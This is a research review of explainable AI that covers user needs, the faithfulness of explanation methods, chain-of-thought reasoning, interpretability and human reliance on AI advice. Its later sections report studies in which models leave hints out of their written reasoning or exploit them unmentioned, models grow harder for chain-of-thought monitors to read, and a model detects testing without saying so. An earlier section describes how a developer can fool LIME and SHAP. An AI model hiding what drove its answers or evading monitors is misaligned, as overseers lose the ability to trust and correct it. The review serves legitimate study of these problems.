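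The survey doesn't show that these doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Its statements about accuracy described a program that was always right, a standard doctors do not expect colleagues to meet either. In the survey, the doctors never had to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was right more often. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

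The sample also has limits. Only 41% of the doctors contacted outside the course replied, and 46% of all respondents had no experience with computers, so many were rating kinds of programs they had never used. Teach and Shortliffe wrote in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

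Later researchers collected people's questions instead of asking them to rate statements. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey gathered questions from the public about context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as the user's location. People wanted to know, among other things, why an application had done something, why it had not done something else, how certain it was and how they could control it. *Questioning the AI* drew on these types of question for its question bank, and added others that existing explanation methods could answer. The researchers then showed the 20 designers the questions on cards and asked which ones their users raised.

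The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank's nine groups. The researchers set aside 22 others that did not apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 included questions that no explanation of a single output would answer, such as how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and how other people had fared with it.

Designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest, and these came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked lowest, which surprised the researchers. The designers disliked accuracy figures because users could not tell what to do with them, but they thought users needed to know whether the system was good enough for a particular task and what kinds of mistakes to expect, which are also questions about performance. Counterfactual questions also ranked low, with only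 three examples, but few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen.

All 20 designers worked for IBM, mainly on tools for analysts and other professionals, and they reported what other people asked, so their answers reveal little about applicants or patients. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) made the question bank part of a design procedure in which designers choose explanation methods based on the questions users ask. They demonstrated it on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

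*What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (Brennen, 2020) draws on 40 interviews and two focus groups, held over nine months with 60 stakeholders. Participants used the terms inconsistently and had several uses in mind, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. The available tools served some of these uses better than others. A survey that only asks whether people want explainable AI may therefore combine answers to different questions.

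The lists have since grown longer. Paterakis and colleagues list 112 questions covering a whole data project, from where the data came from to how good the model is. They describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables, believing it explains the model. The road-safety managers, clinicians or energy traders who receive it then ask why one variable matters more than another, what would happen if they intervened, and whether the data are reliable under all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues base this partly on their own experience of such projects, so it is an informed account of what people ask rather than a measurement. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles and includes, among the established schemes for classifying explanations, one based on the question they answer, such as "why",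 "what if" or "how to".

### When people do not want one

Most people will probably say yes if asked whether they would like an explanation. Saying yes takes almost no effort, but reading an explanation takes time and attention. Langer and colleagues think that a beginner learning to use a system may want a detailed explanation, while an expert using it to get work done may reject the system if it gives any unnecessary information.

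A designer interviewed for *Questioning the AI* said that explanations made it harder to fit the AI smoothly into doctors' work, and that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow unbroken. Another could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about how the AI works in general, but thought doctors would probably welcome some confirmation of how it makes decisions. Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which decision-makers who were short of time were less interested in global explanations and preferred less distracting information. These findings are stronger evidence against long explanations of the whole model than against short answers about the case at hand.

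### Whether reasons are what people want

People who ask for reasons may want something else. One designer of a tool that supports treatment decisions thought that seeing the AI as recommending treatments was "the wrong place to start", because doctors already know how to choose one. The doctors wanted help with everything around the decision, and they disliked explanations of how the system had reached its output. The design team had the program present evidence the way a doctor would look for it, by showing published papers that matched the patient and what they reported for and against the treatment. Doctors could weigh this evidence without knowing how the program worked.

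The same may be true of the loan applicant. She asks why she was refused, but she might be content with proof that the score is reliable, with the loan itself, or with someone who listens to her. One way to find out is to imagine the bank offering her each of these without giving reasons.

| What the bank offers | What this would settle | What she might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on how often its scores are right | whether the formula works in general | whether it is right about her |
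| The loan after all | her need for the money | whether the bank wrongly refuses other people |
| A call with an employee who can reopen the case | her wish for a hearing | what she needs to tell him |

The track record would probably satisfy the loan applicant least. A loan officer or a regulator deals with thousands of scores and can use an error rate to decide how far to rely on them. The applicant has only one score, which may be wrong even if nine in ten are right. She also can't choose whether the bank relies on it.

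The findings on unfavourable outcomes suggest that getting the loan would probably end her questions, which supports the view that she mainly wants a remedy. But a bank cannot lend to everyone, and the people it refuses again need to know what to change or whether they have grounds for a complaint. Giving her reasons is also the only one of these offers that would let her judge whether the bank had treated her fairly.

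The call comes closest to replacing an explanation, because the employee can consider facts that the formula leaves out. Suppose she moved to be nearer a new, more secure job. That might persuade the employee to overlook the five points, but she has no reason to mention it unless she knows that the move counted against her.

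## Whether an explanation reports what the system did

The loan applicant will mention her new job to the employee only if she knows that changing jobs lowered her score. If the bank's explanation gave a different reason, she would prepare the wrong argument, however sensible that reason sounded. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what the system did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

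### How a false explanation can convince

Suppose a second bank refuses everyone who has moved recently, considers nothing else, and keeps this rule secret. An analyst who can see only the applications and the decisions tries to explain the decisions from ten cases.

| Applicants | Monthly income | Recent move | The bank's decision | What the analyst's rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | under €3,000 | yes | refuse | refuse |
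| One | under €3,000 | no | approve | refuse |
| Five | over €3,000 | no | approve | approve |

The analyst concludes that the bank refuses people who earn less than €3,000. His explanation fits nine of the ten decisions and is plausible because lenders usually care about income, but it is wrong about the reason for all four refusals. A refused applicant who believes him might find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again.

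The analyst could have found his mistake by changing one input at a time. Raising the income leaves the refusal in place, while removing the move reverses it. Researchers test explanations of text classifiers in a similar way, by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which may be false. If a bank refuses anyone who has moved or missed a payment, and an applicant has done both, deleting either fact leaves the refusal in place, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

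Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because they could judge faithfulness only if they already understood the model. By this standard, the ratings that Naveed and colleagues collected for their written explanations of fake reviews measured plausibility.

Helping people make better decisions doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to what the system did, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction and takes it for the software's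 reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as something the explainer wants, rather than a quality of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

### How post-hoc methods did in tests

Much of the doubt about post-hoc methods goes back to a few experiments published between 2018 and 2022. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained image networks layer by layer and compared the maps before and after.

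Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that traces the output back through the network and discards negative influences, hardly changed. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel, passed the test, and so did a method called GradCAM. The result for integrated gradients, another popular method, was harder to interpret. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. But the ranking of pixels, from those that counted most for the label to those that counted most against it, was no longer related to the original ranking, which someone looking at the map would probably not have noticed.

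Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels no longer depended on the digit's shape. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network had been trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training.

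*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) softened this verdict by showing that the result depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the test. The 2018 test is therefore a poor reason to prefer one method over the other. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is right, and nobody generally knows what the correct map would look like.

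LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods test a model by running it on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies don't look like real cases. A developer can add a filter that recognises them, so that the program applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the copies. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. One of the paper's demonstrations used the defendant data behind the COMPAS debate.

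This matters most to a regulator, since a company under inspection has a motive to cheat. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, and a regulator with access to the company's code could also look for the filter. But the trick requires a dishonest developer, so it is not evidence of how often LIME and SHAP mislead people when nobody is trying to deceive them.

Even when developers are honest, different methods can give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work. Methods that disagree can both be correct. For the first bank's formula, the attributions and the counterfactuals correctly ranked the inputs in different orders because they measured different things. But an applicant who receives only one ranking cannot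 know that another method would have given her a different one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would reduce some confusion for developers, but explanations that agree can still be wrong in the same way.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected such negative results to continue. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so a determined researcher can always find a case where it doesn't match what the model did. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of case, and whether that is good enough for the purpose. A saliency method might be adequate for finding out which of two objects a network relied on, but not for defending a diagnosis.

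### Rudin's argument

Rudin goes further and argues that people should not use black-box models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions at all. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and the original model would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person receiving it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

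She adds that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Where they are, a bank that uses a black box risks a misleading explanation for no benefit. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, the tutorial says it is "unclear that it is ever actually necessary" to use a black box. One of its examples comes from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's public air quality index with an outside company's secret model.

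The premise about faithfulness is too strong. It applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but a counterfactual is a narrower claim. The statement that €300 more a month would have brought approval is exactly true of the first bank's formula, and the bank can check it by running the formula again. The statement omits most of how the formula works, but that doesn't make it false.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent a black box in some respects and still give people genuine understanding of it. He compares such explanations to idealised models in science. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up no space. This is false, but it still helps people understand real gases because the size of the molecules makes little difference under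 ordinary conditions.

This is a good reply to the claim that any inaccuracy ruins an explanation, but it applies only to explanations that get the important factors right. The analyst's story about income fails even as an idealisation, because it leaves out the one thing the second bank considers. Physicists also know roughly when the simple gas model becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressure, while a patient or borrower who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when it is unreliable.

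Rudin's remedy also needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers first treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

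Whether a black box is worth using depends on how much accuracy people would lose without it. On data that fit in a table, they often lose almost none. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which teams had to explain a black box that predicted whether people would repay home-equity credit. After finding that neural networks and simpler models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead of explaining the black box.

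Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their interpretable model adds up a contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs, and a graph of each contribution lets a doctor read off its size. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The interpretable model scored about 0.86, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored about 0.85.

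Images are harder because a single pixel, unlike income, means nothing by itself, so there are no ready-made variables to put into a short formula. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, much as a birdwatcher might point to a familiar wing pattern. Its accuracy on 200 species was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary networks it was adapted from. Image models have improved a great deal since, so the gap to the best black box may be larger now. Rudin co-authored both this study and the one on credit.

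That network's interpretability is also in doubt. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that even slight flaws from ordinary image compression could lead it to match parts that look nothing alike to a person. The network still showed its comparisons, but a viewer could no longer make sense of them.

The interpretable models Rudin recommends barely exist for language tasks. Nobody has a rule short enough for a person to follow that can summarise a contract or answer a patient's questions as a large language model can. People who need such work done must use a black box or do without, but they can keep the language model out of the decision. In TalkToModel, for instance, the language model only translates the user's questions. A bank could use a language model to discuss a refusal and still calculate the score with a formula that anyone can check.

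Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions like the loan, where the inputs are a few meaningful facts. Many decisions in medicine and law are like this, but reading an X-ray or a witness statement is not.

### Whether a chain of thought reveals the reason

Language models can also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has an advantage over LIME or SHAP because the model itself writes the text, which can influence its answer. But the text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached that answer.

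Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reports what led to its answer in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

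These results covered only two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to their size, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

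| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to mention a hint that involved breaking rules than one that appealed to authority or consistency. This is more reassuring for someone looking for cheating than for a patient, since a medical model seems more likely to be swayed by a doctor's stated opinion than by answers it wasn't supposed to have.

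The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is scored. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly double the rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a scoring method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the main method. The main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas a keyword shows only that the model mentioned it. A model can mention the professor and then present an unrelated argument as its reason.

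Users who read only the final answer may be even less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher comparison based on keywords alone, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that the replies were too short to include any reasons, since the prompt told models to select exactly one answer.

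The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) examines inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one thing is larger than another, then say yes again when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say yes before it began to reason. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

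An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor, a person or program that watches an AI system for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concede in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, but consider the method promising enough to develop alongside others. A monitor that catches most plans to cheat is worth having. But an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the explanation to be faithful in her case, because a factor it leaves out may be the one she could challenge.

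Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity might be fragile, and developers have since reported signs that it is. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. Models became better at solving problems without writing any steps as their general training improved, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could make them better at controlling what their written steps reveal. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute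 reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's own explanation is unreliable, researchers can try to study its computation directly. The field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, long aimed to break a network down into understandable parts and work out how they produce its behaviour. A complete account of that kind would show what caused an output, but it might be far too long for a patient or a judge to use.

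Some of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could help with safety within about eighteen months. This is partly because the team increasingly needs to investigate why models misbehave and worries that the models' written reasoning will reveal less.

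Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. In a project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he preliminarily estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

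Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of an explanation. The loan applicant could know that a neuron detects mentions of moving house and still not know whether it affected her score. To explain that, someone would have to trace how the neuron worked together with thousands of others and then shorten the result so that she could follow it, again leaving things out.

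Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. A more accurate recovery means that the description contains more information about the numbers. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

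The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

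## What explanations do to understanding and reliance

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to someone who misreads or ignores it. Researchers can measure how well people think they understand a system, how well they predict its outputs, and how good their decisions are when they use it. An explanation can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

### Feeling sure without understanding

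People often think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about the mechanism of each, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

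One account of the illusion, in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who can pair a phone with a loudspeaker may feel that they understand Bluetooth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI could deepen the illusion, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that trying to explain even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion, so the overconfidence seems to extend beyond what a person has just failed to explain.

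In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations. They ran a supervised study with 40 participants and an online one with 107 crowd workers. Participants saw SHAP attributions for individual cases in a spreadsheet-like display and formed an idea of how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. The loan applicant's attributions of −5, −4 and −3 could mislead her in the same way, because they look clear but don't let her work out the bank's formula.

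A newer experiment, Schuff, Adel and Vu's *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), had 200 people use a program that judges the sentiment of texts. It measured both how predictable the program felt and how often people predicted its outputs correctly, and varied whether the program gave explanations and how random its outputs were. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. Higher trust in the program was associated with worse predictions.

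*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports from earlier experiments that seeing an explanation can make people trust an AI's recommendations more, whatever the explanation's quality. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which explanations misled even data scientists into trusting machine learning models too much.

### What people learn from explanations

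Explanations can also improve real understanding, depending on their form. In *CoAX* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs, such as whether it would label a wine as high or low quality. Some students saw only how important each input was, not which way it pushed the prediction. One of them decided that a wine was of one type whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, and ignored the actual values. That rule is unreliable because an input's importance depends on its value. Another stopped using the importance scores because they kept leading to wrong predictions. The students who saw signed attributions, like the applicant's −5, all settled on the sensible strategy of adding them up.

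The same three researchers compared weights with if-then rules in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study with 340 participants. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the effects of the inputs roughly add up, and rules helped most with classifying mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. Participants were better at predicting the output for a given case than at finding an input change that would alter it. This is a reason to tell a refused borrower which change would have got her approved, even if she already has the formula.

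Explanations can also teach people about the subject itself. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people practised estimating blood alcohol levels and were then tested. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations during practice were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The gain is small, but participants had to apply what they had learned to cases they had not seen.

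### Measuring reliance

A person who gets advice from an AI system has to decide each time whether to follow it. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose an AI system recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer, who makes the final decisions, accepts 76 of the 80 correct recommendations (95%) and corrects 2 of the 20 errors (10%). His decisions are right 78 times, two fewer than the AI alone, because he overrules four correct recommendations and corrects only two wrong ones. The table shows how two different explanations might change his decisions.

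| What the officer sees | Correct advice accepted | Errors corrected | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |
| An explanation that exposes many errors | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |
| An explanation that makes him accept everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

The explanation in the last row raises accuracy by two points, although the officer no longer catches any errors. A researcher who measured only accuracy would count it as a success, but the bank could get the same accuracy without the officer.

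In general, if the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the person accepts a share a of its correct outputs and corrects a share c of its errors, the two together are right in p × a + (1 − p) × c of cases. They beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than he introduces. Here he introduces four, so he has to correct more than four of the AI's 20 errors, or over 20%. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and he still overruled one correct output in twenty, he would introduce 4.75 errors per 100 decisions and would have to correct more than 95% of the AI's five errors.

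Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Two loan applications may be identical and get the same recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although he could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when people follow the AI if it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise trust their own judgement. This is fairer to the officer, but it requires estimating who is more likely to be right, whereas the usual definition only requires counting outcomes.

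Perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them see when it is right. Both people rely on the AI perfectly, but Avery's accuracy only rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

### What people did with explained advice

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but many of them used an AI that was much better at the task than the participants. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone reached 87.0%, so participants could have improved by following it blindly.

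Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions like those on US law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version. Those judging reviews could earn a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

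On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone, and with highlighted words added they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a researcher did not help significantly more than those chosen by LIME, so poor explanations were probably not the whole problem.

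Perhaps people accept wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the question. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before seeing them.

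| Share of meals in which people found the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, presumably because they also rejected more correct suggestions. Everyone who had the AI could also see its explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused the overreliance.

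The designs that made people think had other drawbacks. Participants found them more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from the designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

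Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

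The drawn route reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium ones. A route saves a great deal of effort in a large maze, but little in one that people can solve quickly themselves. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow and did no better than the answer alone. Overreliance fell to zero when the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, although only 15 people saw this version. People were also less likely to accept wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than one cent.

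These results suggest that people can catch more errors when checking is easy or worthwhile. But the simulated explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An explanation of a real model's output may look equally reasonable whether the output is right or wrong.

### What the reviews found

The largest review of the earlier experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people performed with it. The review combined 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

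It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

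Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. Their result doesn't fully support that suggestion, because an average over many kinds of explanation can hide one that works. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to test how explanations interact with other features, such as the type of AI.

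The newer review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), seems at first to contradict their older one, because it found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. The review used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

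Explanations could produce that gain merely by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are, so it is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The loan officer also does better than he would alone when he accepts everything. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and how the combination compares with the better of the human or the AI alone. They describe the analysis as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

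*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, meaning whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five, and had no effect or an unclear one in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they reveal little about professionals such as doctors, who know their subject and may be better at spotting a bad recommendation.

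### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that the results vary so much because an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. By "help" they mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

For example, finding the way out of a maze may take a long search, but checking a proposed route only means following a line. A passage from a trusted source can also make an answer easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer quickly.

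Highlighted words in a film review usually don't let a reader check the AI's answer. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may faithfully show what the AI relied on, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. That is plausible for someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer, but a person contesting a decision still needs a faithful explanation.

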